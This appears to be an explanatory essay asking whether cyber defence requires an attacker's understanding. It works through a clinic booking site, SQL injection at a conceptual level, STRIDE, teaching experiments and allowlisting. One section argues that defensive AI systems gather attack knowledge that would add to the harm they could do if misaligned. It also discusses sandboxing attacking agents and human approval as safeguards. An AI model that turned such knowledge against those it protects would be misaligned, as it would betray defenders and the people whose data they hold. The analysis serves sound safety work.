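# Does defending a system require an attacker's understanding of it?

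## The question and the five kinds of knowledge it involves

Computer security is the practice of keeping computers and the information on them under their owners' control. Companies have long paid specialists to test their networks by breaking into them, and many practitioners believe that nobody can defend a system well without knowing its weak points, studying its enemies and being able to attack it. This view matters for another reason now that AI systems do defensive work. If it is right, an AI system that protects hospitals or power companies gains, by doing its job, the knowledge that would make it most dangerous if its aims were wrong. Whether the view is right depends heavily on what "an attacker's understanding" means, because the phrase covers several kinds of knowledge, and it is possible to have some without the others.

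### A clinic's appointment website

Suppose a clinic has four doctors and a website for booking appointments. A patient logs in, picks a time and types the reason for the visit. A program on a rented server stores this in a database, and the receptionists see the day's appointments through a staff page with its own login. A technician comes in two days a week. Practices like this do suffer break-ins. *Oregon Dental Practice Reports Two Data Breaches Affecting More Than 31,000 Patients* (Alder, 2026) covers one such case, at Hood River Dental.

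Suppose the staff page has a search box for patients' names, and the program builds its database command by pasting in whatever the receptionist types. A surname does no harm, but the database's command language, SQL, is also text, so someone who types SQL into the box can change what the command does. The search box has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone could use to make a system do what its owner forbids. The typed SQL is an *exploit*, a working input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A simple exploit adds a condition that is true of every record, so that a search for one patient returns all of them. If the technician rewrites the search so that typed text can no longer alter the command, the rewrite is a *patch*, a change that removes a vulnerability.

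Vulnerabilities also occur outside the code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, and many of them include weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls. In *Vulnerability*, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of newly found flaws, names configuration decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes. So a password on a sticky note at the front desk counts as a vulnerability, as does a test copy of the database that the technician forgot to take offline.

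A *threat model* is a statement of what the defender wants to protect, from whom, and what the defender assumes those opponents can do. The clinic's threat model might fit on one page. The clinic wants to protect its patients' records and its ability to see patients. It worries about criminals who scan the internet for poorly secured sites, and about a former receptionist with a grudge. It assumes that the criminals can send its site any request and buy stolen passwords, but will not break into the building. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, by Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and twelve other practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what we are working on, what can go wrong, what we will do about it, and whether we did a good enough job.

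A *red team* consists of people or AI systems that the owner authorises to attack a system in order to test its defences. NIST's *red team* mentions only people, and also gives the team the job of demonstrating what works for the defenders. *Threat intelligence* is collected information about actual attackers, their tools and their habits. *Cyber threat intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, distinguishes it from raw data. A list of malicious internet addresses is data, whereas intelligence would be an assessment of which criminals are likely to attack a given organisation, how they would do it, and what the organisation should therefore spend money on.

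### The argument in four premises

Practitioners argue strongly for an attacker's understanding. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *What is Threat-Informed Defense?* recommends building defences on a deep understanding of how adversaries work. The Center belongs to MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) describes defenders who read their adversaries' playbooks and arrange their defences to match. The Center's director, Jon Baker, described studying adversaries in technical depth to see one's own defences from their side, according to *Be Fearless Podcast*, MITRE's article on his appearance on a podcast from the security company SquareX.

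Others apply this idea to AI. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that AI agents will make tailored attacks cheap enough to aim at thousands of small targets, and that defenders must therefore build their own attacking agents to predict attacks. *Hephaestus* (2026), a proposal for an AI system that does security research, treats dual use as intrinsic to the field because many of the abilities that good research requires also help attackers. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that defenders can already use generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code.

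These ideas supply the material for an argument about how far people must be able to trust a defensive AI system. A *misaligned* AI system is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend; the stronger a system's alignment, the better the grounds for thinking that it does not. The argument runs:

1. Effective defence requires an attacker's understanding of the system.
2. An AI system that does the defending must hold that understanding itself.
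3. The understanding adds materially to the harm the AI system could do if it were misaligned.
4. Safeguards do not cancel the addition.

Therefore, an AI system that does defensive work needs alignment as strong as one whose work openly involves attacking.

The conclusion matters because a product that writes patches looks much less dangerous than one that writes exploits, and a developer might reasonably have planned to worry less about it. Each premise also adds a separate claim. Someone could accept that defence requires an attacker's understanding and still deny that the AI system must be the one to hold it. Assessing "materially" in premise 3 means comparing the AI system with the understanding to the same system without it, which is different from asking whether the system is dangerous at all. The safeguards in premise 4 include anything that limits what a misaligned system could do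 with what it knows, such as a human who approves its actions or a server that it cannot reach. The practitioners' case for premise 1 leaves open whether premises 2 to 4 are true.

### Five kinds of knowledge

"An attacker's understanding" bundles together at least five things.

*System knowledge* is knowing how a system is built, what it should do and what in it is worth protecting. At the clinic, this includes knowing that patients and staff use the same database, that the "reason for visit" field holds the most private information on the server, and that almost nobody books at three in the morning. The owner starts with most of this knowledge, while an attacker has to piece it together from outside.

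*Knowledge of weak points* is knowing the particular vulnerabilities and gaps this system has now. These change over time. The technician removes one by installing a patch, and a new online form requested by a doctor may add another. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense similarly observes that, across a whole organisation, new software and changed settings can open gaps and can also stop an existing alarm from working.

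*Knowledge of techniques* is knowing the general methods people use to attack systems of this kind. Anyone who has read about SQL injection, the trick with the search box, has some of it, even if they have never visited the clinic's site.

*Knowledge of adversaries* is knowing who is likely to attack, what they want and how they usually act. A gang that encrypts files and demands payment behaves differently from an ex-employee who wants to read one patient's notes, so the clinic would need different defenses against them.

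*Attack skill* is the ability to carry out an attack, not just describe one. It is easy to underestimate how much this differs from knowledge of techniques. A student may explain SQL injection correctly in an exam but fail to exploit a real search box that drops quotation marks, cuts the input off at twenty characters and never shows an error message. The student lacks the ability to try something, interpret a faint sign of what went wrong and adjust.

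Some of this knowledge is local, meaning that it is true only of one particular system, and general ability is not enough to learn it without access to that system. System knowledge and knowledge of weak points are mostly local. Techniques and attack skill are general, because what works on the clinic's search box works on many others. Knowledge of adversaries falls in between. A gang's habits are the same whoever the victim is, but which gangs matter to the clinic depends on facts about the clinic. Those facts are easy to find. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense identifies relevant adversaries by factors such as an organisation's industry and location, and the clinic lists both on its front page.

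Knowledge of weak points is partly general and partly local. NIST's glossary defines a *weakness*, in one of its entries, as a condition in software or hardware that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances. Pasting typed text into database commands is a weakness that any textbook on web security will describe, but the fact that the clinic's search box does this is local. A similar division applies to commercial software. NIST notes that several organisations maintain public databases of vulnerabilities, arranged by version number. If the clinic bought its booking program from a company with a thousand other customers, a flaw in version 4.2 may be known to anyone who looks for it. The fact that this clinic still runs version 4.2 is local, but only as long as the site does not show its version number to every visitor.

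Local knowledge matters because skill is less effective without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI models' results on tests where they analyse source code do not reliably carry over to settings where an attacker cannot see the code. Similarly, IEEE's *Penetration Testing* says that a human tester with full documentation and source code can find flaws in a program's logic that would be hard to discover from outside. An AI system defending a program may well have both general and local knowledge, since its training gives it the first and its job gives it access to the second. The two raise different concerns because a developer might limit the system's access without changing its training.

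### What "requires" could mean

Premise 1 also uses the word "requires" loosely. In the strongest sense, defence requires a piece of knowledge if the defence is impossible without it. For example, nobody can restore the clinic's appointment book without knowing where the program keeps it.

In a weaker sense, a defence requires the knowledge if it would still work without it but would stop fewer attacks or cost more, and nothing else the defender could reasonably get would make up for the loss. A clinic that knows nothing about who attacks clinics can still buy sensible protection, but it will probably also buy some protection against things that never happen.

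In a still weaker relation, the knowledge may help without being necessary. It speeds up the work or makes its purpose clearer, but a defender without it can reach the same standard in another way. For example, a programmer who has emptied a practice database through a search box may take more care with search boxes afterward, but a colleague who has never done so and follows a sound coding rule every time writes search boxes that are just as safe.

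People easily confuse these senses, so it helps to ask which one an author's argument supports. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls the use of adversary knowledge one of the most effective ways to manage a security programme, which is a claim that defence is worse without it. Zhuo and colleagues use a stronger word, "must", but their reason is also comparative: defenders who do not build attacking agents will fall behind attackers who do. By contrast, the *Threat Modeling Manifesto* says that threat modelling needs no innate ability or unique mindset, and it lists exaggerated attention to adversaries or techniques among the habits that harm it.

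The argument about AI does not depend on the strongest sense of "require". If defence is merely worse without an attacker's understanding, customers will prefer AI defenders that have it, and developers will supply them. But if the understanding only helps, a worried developer could leave it out and lose little but time, and the argument would fail at its first step.

### Who must hold the knowledge, and when

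A defence can require knowledge that no single defender has. An organisation and its suppliers might hold the knowledge together, or one person or one AI model might hold it. Premise 2 concerns only what one AI model knows.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes a prioritised list of defensive measures that lets people use knowledge of attacks without having much of it themselves. The first principle behind the list is "offense informs defense", which means that CIS's experts study attacks that have succeeded and include only measures that demonstrably stop attacks of a known kind. The basic tier has 56 safeguards, chosen so that small and medium-sized organisations with limited security expertise can put them in place themselves. The clinic's technician, working down the list, uses other people's knowledge of techniques and adversaries without acquiring much of it. The technician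 still needs system knowledge, because the people who wrote the list have never seen the clinic's server.

CIS intends the 56 safeguards for organisations whose data is not very sensitive, mainly employee and financial information, and for defence against untargeted attacks. Patients' reasons for seeing a doctor are more sensitive. The clinic should probably treat the safeguards as a minimum and get advice on what else it needs, which again means using someone else's knowledge.

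AI systems could divide the knowledge in a similar way. Zhuo and colleagues want AI agents to learn hacking, but would confine the attacking agents to audited practice environments, cut off from the public internet. There the agents would find vulnerabilities and prove them with working attacks. People would turn the records of those attacks into suggested patches and tests, and would release separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair. The organisation would then have attack skill that the AI model guarding the clinic is supposed to lack. The plan depends on whether a model can be good at repair and still poor at attack, which is an empirical question.

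The knowledge needed also depends on the stage of work. A programmer designing a site needs system knowledge and good rules, but not a list of current weak points, since the site does not exist yet. Once the site is running, someone has to know which patches are missing and whether last night's burst of logins was normal. Testing requires attack skill, perhaps for one week a year. An AI system that only reviews designs might never touch the live server. One that designs, runs and tests the site will eventually collect all five kinds of knowledge about it, and the four-premise argument looks most natural in that case.

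### Five defences for the clinic

The clinic could adopt any of the following five measures without the others. For each measure, the table shows the knowledge behind it, the sense in which the measure requires that knowledge, who could hold it, and at what stage they would use it.

| Defence | Impossible without | Worse without | Merely helped by | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested backups | System knowledge | A little knowledge of techniques | Knowledge of adversaries | Technician, in daily running |
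| Multi-factor login | System knowledge | Knowledge of techniques | Knowledge of adversaries | Login supplier and technician, mostly at design |
| Database queries that user input cannot alter | System knowledge | Nothing further | Knowledge of techniques and weak points; attack skill | Programmer, at design |
| Intrusion alarm | Knowledge of techniques, or system knowledge, depending on the type | Knowledge of adversaries and weak points | Attack skill | Alarm supplier and technician, in daily running |
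| Hired penetration test | Attack skill and knowledge of techniques | System knowledge | Knowledge of adversaries | Outside testers, in testing |

Backups are the least adversarial of the five. The technician copies the database every night, and every few months restores a copy onto a spare machine to check that the clinic could run from it. This works equally well whether a criminal encrypts the server, a disk fails or a receptionist deletes the wrong month. The technician must know which files matter, how quickly they change and how to rebuild the booking program around them. One fact about attackers matters: someone who controls the server will often try to destroy the backups too, so at least one copy should be kept where the server cannot reach it. The technician can follow that rule without knowing how such an attack proceeds. Backups do nothing to stop someone from copying the records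 and publishing them.

Multi-factor login asks staff for a second proof of identity as well as a password, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key. A stolen password alone then no longer opens the staff page. GAO describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used stolen login details to get into several devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor login. The clinic's main difficulty is knowing every way in. If the technician protects the staff page but forgets the supplier's remote-access account, an attacker can use that account. Knowledge of techniques improves the choice of second proof. For example, a hardware key is safer than a code because a caller can talk a receptionist into reading out a code. The company that sells the login system can make that choice for all its customers.

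A cleaner remedy for the search box is for the programmer to write the whole database command in advance, with a placeholder for the patient's name, and have the program send the typed text separately. The database then always treats the text as a name to look up. In an example from the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that offers free guidance on secure software, an attacker types a name followed by a condition that is always true. The database looks for a user whose name is that entire string and finds none. The protection works for any input, so the programmer does not have to foresee what people will type. On an old site, the programmer has to find every command that the program assembles from typed text. This means searching the code for a pattern, and the programmer can rewrite each command without working out whether an attacker could have used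 it.

The rule has limits. Placeholders cannot stand for table names, column names or sort direction, so OWASP recommends checking those inputs against a list of permitted values. Placeholders also do not stop a logged-in patient from changing the appointment number in a request to someone else's. That number is valid input, so recognizing the request as wrong requires system knowledge, namely who may see which appointment.

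An intrusion alarm is software that watches the server and warns the technician of a possible attack. In a chapter on such systems, Noel, Wijesekera and Youman distinguish two strategies. Misuse detection compares events with known patterns of intrusion, so somebody has to know the techniques and write the patterns down. In practice, a supplier does this for many customers at once. The supplier uses knowledge of adversaries to decide which patterns to address first, and the technician uses knowledge of weak points to decide which machine to watch most closely. Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal behaviour, so it requires knowing what is normal at this clinic, which the supplier cannot know. For example, two hundred record searches in an hour would be alarming on a Sunday but unremarkable on the morning the flu vaccine arrives.

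The penetration test is the only measure that requires attack skill. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. The clinic can hire someone with that skill, and the UK government's guidance *Penetration testing* (2016) advises teams that do not know what to test to ask a security expert or a qualified third party. The clinic also decides how much local knowledge to give the tester. In IEEE's terms, a black-box tester gets only the identity of the target, a grey-box tester gets partial information or access, such as an ordinary user's account, and a white-box tester gets the documentation, network diagrams and source code.

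It is less clear how much the clinic should rely on the test. NCSC calls penetration testing a great way of finding vulnerabilities. But in guidance reproduced in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, it warns against making testing the primary way to find them, and compares it to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that the daily bookkeeping is done properly. The two statements are compatible if the clinic already has someone looking for missing patches and careless settings between tests. If it doesn't, the testers will spend an expensive week finding problems that the technician could have found with a checklist.

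The testers leave behind a report that consists almost entirely of knowledge of weak points. It needs careful storage, since a thief who reads it can skip much of the exploring. The report also lets someone use this knowledge without the skill that produced it. The technician can read that text typed into the search box can alter a database command, rewrite the search with a placeholder, and ask the testers to try again, all without learning to write the exploit.

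## Whether defenders should learn to think like attackers

The clinic's technician can repair the search box once a tester explains the flaw, but somebody has to notice it first. Many computer security teachers believe that noticing flaws depends on a habit of mind, and that defenders should therefore learn to think like attackers. If so, good defenders will share an important part of an attacker's understanding even if they never break into anything.

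### The case for the security mindset

The best-known version of the argument comes from Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer who writes about security for general readers. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for the buyer's address so that the company could post them. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote down. He calls this way of thinking the *security mindset*. Engineers think about how to make something work, and security professionals also think about how someone could make it fail.

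Schneier points to a course Tadayoshi Kohno taught at the University of Washington, in which students wrote security reviews of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealer's service desk by giving only her last name. Most customers would be glad it was so quick, but she considered how a thief could steal a car the same way.

She could see this without any practice at stealing cars. She knew a little about how the desk worked, asked what would happen if a customer lied, and found a weak point. Schneier says that people with the mindset don't have to exploit the flaws they find. His argument therefore supports a habit of asking hostile questions, which is much less than skill at attacking systems. He claims that people without this habit will never notice most security problems. He also thinks it is far harder to teach than cryptography or even safecracking, though he offers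 this as a professional's impression.

Some teachers have tried to teach students to think like attackers by having them break rules. Conti and Caroland argue in *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru* that students who have learned never to cheat are at a disadvantage against adversaries who do. They gave a cyberwarfare class very little notice of an exam on the first 100 digits of pi, told the students to cheat, and promised to fail anyone they caught. According to the excerpts in Schneier on Security's *Teaching the Security Mindset*, they caught none of the 20 students. One student noticed that the instructors gave out no official exam paper and handed in a sheet of digits written out beforehand. Another learned ten digits and made up the other ninety, correctly guessing that nobody would check.

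The students clearly found real weaknesses in the exam, but it is less clear that they became better at designing an exam themselves. Alan Kaminsky, a computer science professor who read the blog, objected that the instructors had no comparison group. He wanted them to wait a year, have 20 students who had done the exercise and 20 who had not each build a secure system, and compare the results.

Kranch (2019), in *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, makes a more systematic case for teaching attack first. Kranch, who taught at the US Military Academy, used textbooks, syllabuses and lab manuals to check which of 116 core security concepts were covered by attack-based and defence-based teaching. Attack-based teaching covered 103 and defence-based teaching 110, with 97 covered by both. He still recommends starting with attack, even for future defenders, because he thinks it motivates students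 better and teaches them to persist. He may be right, but he did not measure what students could do after either kind of course.

### Shostack's objection

Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, used to tell developers to think like attackers but stopped. He explains why in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. In 2006, when he was new at Microsoft, a developer took him aside after a meeting. Swearing a good deal, the developer said that he himself had no idea how an attacker thought, and that if Shostack expected him to read a book about it, Shostack could write the features customers were paying for in the meantime.

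In an earlier post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Think Like An Attacker?*, Shostack compares the advice to telling someone to think like a professional chef. Most people who can cook do not know how a chef plans a menu or gets a hundred dinners out in an hour, and the instruction does not help them find out. He accepts that people can learn to think like attackers, but objects that it takes a university term or more, that most developers will never do it, and that the advice makes them feel stupid.

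He also doubts that people who try to think like attackers will get it right. He cites President Obama's remark that tribal division in Libya was greater than American analysts had expected. If a government with a huge intelligence budget can misjudge a society that isn't hiding, a software developer will probably misjudge a foreign military hacking unit. But this objection concerns knowledge of adversaries, and Schneier's student at the service desk had not tried to imagine any particular thief.

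John Kelsey, who had worked as a security consultant, defended the advice to think like an attacker in a comment on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He had often found serious problems by sitting down with a system's designer and asking why he couldn't do this or that. The designer, he said, usually had all the information needed to find the attack. But designers like their systems and want them to be secure, so they had spent their time on reasons why attacks would fail instead of looking for ones that would work. He admitted that some attacks depend on technical knowledge a designer may lack, and he suspected, though he had no data, that thinking like an attacker is partly a talent.

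Kelsey's account partly supports Shostack's case. If a few hostile questions can get the answers from a designer, someone could write those questions down for designers who would never think of them.

Microsoft moved in this direction by starting its threat modelling from the design of the software, which a developer could be expected to know. Shostack writes on the company's security blog that some of its earlier methods had as many as 11 steps, and that some of the steps made sense only to experts. One step was to list the component's "assets", and a developer working on a graphics library would get stuck because it is not obvious what a graphics library owns. Security experts had worked out these methods for themselves, but Microsoft was asking every feature team to use them.

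Microsoft also used "threat model" more narrowly than many others do. Shostack explains that the company meant the attacks a team wants to stop, while others often mean the attackers. Under Microsoft's definition, a team can write a threat model without knowing about its adversaries, though it still needs to know something about attack techniques.

### STRIDE on one data flow

Much of that knowledge comes in a checklist called STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. Each letter stands for a kind of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

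Suppose the clinic's programmer applies it to appointment booking. The programmer first draws the design, with a box for the patient's browser, a box for the booking program and an arrow between them. The programmer then notes that the arrow carries proof that the patient has logged in, the chosen time and the reason for the visit. A dotted line across the arrow marks where data passes from a machine the clinic doesn't control to one it does. Arrows that cross such a line deserve the most attention. The programmer then works through the six letters for the arrow and both boxes.

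| Threat | Question about the booking request | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | Could anyone but this patient send it? | A login that expires |
| Tampering: changing data | Could someone alter the request on the way, or could the sender put in values that the web page would never allow? | An encrypted connection, and a second check of every value on the server |
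| Repudiation: denying an action | If a patient denies making the booking, can the clinic tell who is right? | A log that patients and receptionists cannot edit |
| Information disclosure: revealing data | Could anyone else read the reason for the visit? | Encryption, and no medical details in web addresses or error messages |
| Denial of service: making a system unusable | Could a flood of requests stop other patients from booking? | A limit on requests from each sender |
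| Elevation of privilege: gaining forbidden powers | Could the request make the program do something that only staff may do? | Permission checks on the server, and database commands with placeholders |

The last step is to turn each unaddressed threat into a task assigned to someone. Shostack notes that teams using the older methods often found threats but did not know what to do with them.

The checklist condenses a fair amount of knowledge, gained by studying what attackers do, into six headings, so a programmer can ask about tampering without having carried out an attack. One fact behind the headings, which a developer can learn as a rule in a minute, is that the program at the other end of a connection may not be the one the clinic wrote. For this reason, Larry Osterman, a Microsoft developer whom Shostack quotes, repeatedly had to tell his team that checking a value in the user's program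 was not enough.

Some STRIDE headings require the programmer to know more about attacks than others. Someone who has never heard of SQL injection could reach "elevation of privilege", see that the booking page has no link to any staff function, and write "no threat". The heading prompts the right question, but answering it requires either knowing the technique or having a coding rule from someone who does. STRIDE therefore reduces how much each developer must know about attacks, but the organisation still depends on people who know more.

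Shostack concedes on the Shostack + Friends Blog that defenders must still pay attention to what real attackers do, but he writes that they need not put themselves in the attackers' place to defend against it. Osterman also doesn't completely reject the advice to think like an attacker. He says a team that simply sits in a room and asks what the bad guys might do is far better off than one that does nothing. But not everyone can do this, and people miss things without a structure.

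### The experiment in Aachen

None of this shows whether learning to attack makes people better at defending. Martin Mink, who had taught attack-based courses at RWTH Aachen, a technical university in Germany, set out to test that. He had also co-written the report *An Offensive Approach to Teaching Information Security* (Dornseif, Gärtner and colleagues, 2005), which argued that students need practical experience of how security systems fail.

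Mink's doctoral thesis, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009), describes an experiment from March 2007. More than 100 people applied for 48 places, and about 40 took part. Mink used a written test to sort the students into groups with little or much prior knowledge, then assigned them at random to an attack-focused or a defence-focused course. Each course lasted three days. The students did not know that they were in an experiment or that the course had a second version.

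Both groups heard the same lectures, and only the exercises differed. In one module, the attack group practised removing the traces of a break-in, while the defence group practised finding them. In another, the attack group intercepted passwords on the network, while the defence group set up encrypted email.

At the end of the third day every student took the same practical test, in which they had to secure a company computer as if they had just taken charge of it. Mink had planted 12 flaws on it, including weak passwords, an extra account with full control of the machine and a hidden rootkit, which is software that conceals an intruder. A second "rootkit" was a harmless file that set off the scanning program, which Mink included to see whether students would believe whatever the scanner reported. There were also three configuration tasks, so the maximum score was 15. The table gives the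 average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Prior knowledge | Attack course | Defence course |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.41 (3.9 to 6.85) | 5.45 (4.0 to 6.8) |
| Much | 6.82 (5.7 to 7.9) | 5.96 (4.3 to 7.6) |
| All students | 6.11 (5.2 to 7.0) | 5.70 (4.7 to 6.75) |

The attack group did slightly better overall, but the intervals overlap almost entirely. Mink reports a p-value of 0.529, so if the two courses were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. This does not show that the courses are equally good. A rough calculation from his figures suggests that the attack course could have made students between about one point worse and nearly two points better.

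The middle row is also not reliable evidence that attack training helps people who already know the basics. The p-value for such a pattern was 0.489, and the experiment was too small to confirm even that students who knew more at the start did better at the end (p = 0.145).

The written test favoured the attack course more clearly. Out of 41 points, the attack group's average rose from about 19.6 to 28.2 and the defence group's from 19.9 to 25.5. But Mink ran no significance test on this difference. The defence course also ran a week earlier, when the computers kept crashing, so lectures started late and the teachers had to cut exercises and skip some discussions of the answers. By the second week they had dealt with the worst of the technical problems and were giving the lectures more confidently. These differences in teaching conditions could account for some or all of the gap.

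When searching the machine, students from the attack course tended to look first for rootkits and eavesdropping software, while students from the defence course tended to start with weak passwords and unnecessary network services. Mink suggests that the attack group had a better sense of which dangers were serious. But the defence group's order may also have been reasonable, since attackers often get in through weak passwords.

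He also found it hard to separate offensive from defensive content. Administrators use password crackers and network scanners to check their own systems, so both courses included them. Both groups also installed a rootkit, flooded their own machines with connection requests, and did identical exercises on firewalls and web applications. The experiment therefore compared students who had a lot of attack practice with students who had somewhat less, and it doesn't show how students with none would do.

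Mink repeated the experiment in Mannheim and Aachen in early 2008, with a sharper difference between the two groups' courses. This time only the attack group used password crackers, while the defence group spent more time on rules for choosing passwords. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) again reports only a tendency in favour of the attack-based approach. Mink could not combine the two runs into one larger experiment because he had changed the courses and the tests.

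### Students who wrote both defences and attacks

A study at New York University compared the same people's skill at defence and attack, using an assignment from *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* (Cappos and Weiss, 2014). Each student first writes a small program that stands between a user and a file and enforces permissions. The user may have permission to read, to overwrite existing data, to add new data at the end, or any combination of these. If a user who may overwrite but not add sends data that runs past the end of the file, the program should write the part that fits and drop the rest. The students then receive one another's programs and write attacks on them. Cappos and Weiss report that in earlier classes, classmates found flaws in about 80% of the defences, and most of the instructors who tried the task also made mistakes.

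Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, analysed a class of 75 students from autumn 2013. The class produced 61 working defences, and 68 students wrote at least one usable attack. The researchers ran all 325 attacks against all 61 defences, and individual students broke between 23% and 92% of the defences. Attacks aimed at a hidden assumption were among the most effective. For example, many programs worked properly only with one file open at a time, so opening two caused an error.

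Hooshangi and colleagues found that students who wrote good defences also wrote good attacks, but many good attackers had written poor defences. They say that attack ability "did not correlate" with defence ability, which is an odd way to describe this one-sided pattern because a correlation is the same in both directions. They suggest that writing a good defence involves thinking of possible attacks and handling them, while a good attacker may fail to apply the same thinking to their own code.

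This finding gives some support to both sides. It counts against the idea that learning to attack is enough to make someone a good defender, and the researchers suggest that teachers might do better to emphasise defence. But it also fits the view that people who defend well end up able to attack. The researchers warn that they have not shown causation, and fluency in programming could easily explain why some students did well at both attack and defence. Everyone also attacked after spending a week on a defence against the same kind of attack, so the study cannot show how well these students would have attacked a kind of program they had never built.

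The attackers could also read the code they were attacking, which real intruders often cannot do. Näf and Basin (2008), in *Two Approaches to an Information Security Laboratory*, describe a course at ETH Zurich built around this kind of access. Teams of students swap systems, passwords included, and review each other's work instead of competing over live systems. Näf and Basin argue that full access makes many weaknesses easier to spot, such as careless file permissions or poor backups. Reviewers can also report flaws that nobody could exploit right away, such as an encryption key that is too short but would still take a long time to break. Students liked the course, but nobody tested whether it made them better defenders than a live contest would have.

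### From students to professionals

Mink's students took a three-day course with about an hour of exercises in each module, and most modules covered several techniques. That is probably too little practice to acquire much attack skill, so his result mostly concerns what a short course should contain. We can learn very little from it about professional red teams or people who have attacked systems for ten years.

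The tests also differ from professional work. Mink's 12 flaws were mostly familiar, and a careful person with a checklist could find many of them. If Schneier is right about the security mindset, it should matter most where no checklist exists, as when a company invents a new way to hand over cars. Professionals may have worked with their own systems for years, whereas Mink's students had used theirs for only three days. That familiarity could make attack training less important for professionals, or it could give them more knowledge to use with the training, as with Kelsey's designers.

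The New York finding that a person can be good at breaking programs and bad at writing secure ones probably carries over better to employed developers. Some examples are enough to show that such people exist, and there is no obvious reason why none of them would have jobs as developers. An employer who hires a developer because of successful attacks should therefore also look at the developer's own code.

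Research with working professionals has mostly asked for their opinions. In *CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021), 81 participants from industry rated exercises meant to raise developers' awareness of secure coding. They considered both purely defensive exercises and those that mixed defence with attack suitable, but agreed more strongly that the defensive ones were. This is some evidence against the idea that developers need to attack things to stay interested, though it does not show which exercises led to safer code.

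A better study would follow Kaminsky's suggestion with working developers. It would randomly assign some to attack training and others to equally long training in design and review, then count the flaws in what they built over the following year. Scores from hacking contests would be a poor substitute, because the contests reward attack and the scores no longer reliably measure a person's own ability. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an AI agent, assembled from publicly available parts, that came first in a contest against student teams.

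## Defences that hold whatever method the attacker uses

The placeholder protects the clinic's search box even from text that the programmer never imagined. Some security engineers want far more of computer defence to work this way, and at least one has argued that defenders who study attacks are mostly wasting their time. Where such a defence is available, a defender can stop a whole class of attacks without knowing how to carry out any of them, which weakens the first premise of the argument about AI.

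### Permitting only what is known to be good

Marcus Ranum, an engineer who wrote a firewall product in 1994, criticises "enumerating badness" in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The term means listing every known bad thing and blocking whatever is on the list. He thinks this habit began when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By 2005 a typical antivirus program listed more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 programs that he wanted to run. If it ran only those 30, it would block all 75,000 viruses and any new ones.

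Ranum did something similar for a bank's website. The client wanted the machine that distributes incoming requests to recognise and discard attacks. Ranum persuaded it to list every correctly formed web address on the site instead, and to divert all other requests to a locked-down server holding only images and error pages. He reports that the site held up well, though he was the consultant on the project.

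A list of permitted programs takes a lot of system knowledge, because people can't do their jobs unless it is nearly complete. Ranum expects executives to object that nobody could know every program on their networks, and he replies that a chief technology officer should know what the technology is doing. His reply somewhat understates the difficulty, since a rough idea is enough for planning a budget but not for writing the list. The clinic could probably write one in an afternoon, but a hospital with thousands of machines would need someone to maintain it permanently.

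Permitted input can also carry an attack. The clinic's programmer might allow only letters, spaces, hyphens and apostrophes in the search box, since most surnames need nothing else. The receptionist needs the apostrophe to search for O'Brien, but in SQL it also marks the end of a piece of text, so an attacker can use it to end the name and add to the command. Someone who knows SQL can write a condition that is always true using only the permitted characters. A programmer who had never heard of SQL injection would have no reason to worry about the apostrophe, but the placeholder would still prevent the attack.

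Ranum also advises defenders against learning to hack. He argues that a particular exploit is useless once everyone has installed the patch, so defenders would do better to learn how to design systems that resist attack. He is right about particular exploits, but general techniques stay useful much longer. People already knew about SQL injection when he wrote, and OWASP still publishes guidance on it.

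### Security against every adversary

Cryptographers have worked out precisely what it would mean for a defence to hold against any method. As Shoup (2004) explains, they typically define security with a game between an adversary and a *challenger*, which plays the honest side. Suppose the clinic wants to encrypt the reason for a patient's visit. The game for public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it, goes like this:

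1. The challenger makes a public key and a private key, and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, say "flu shot" and "HIV test".
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and sends the adversary the result.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

The adversary's *advantage* measures how much better it does than chance:

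|Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|

An adversary that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one that is right three-quarters of the time has an advantage of 1/4. The formula uses the absolute value because an adversary that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since an attacker can reverse the wrong answers.

The encryption is secure if every adversary within a stated limit on computation has a *negligible* advantage. This means that as the key length n increases, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. For example, an advantage of 1/2ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n² is not.

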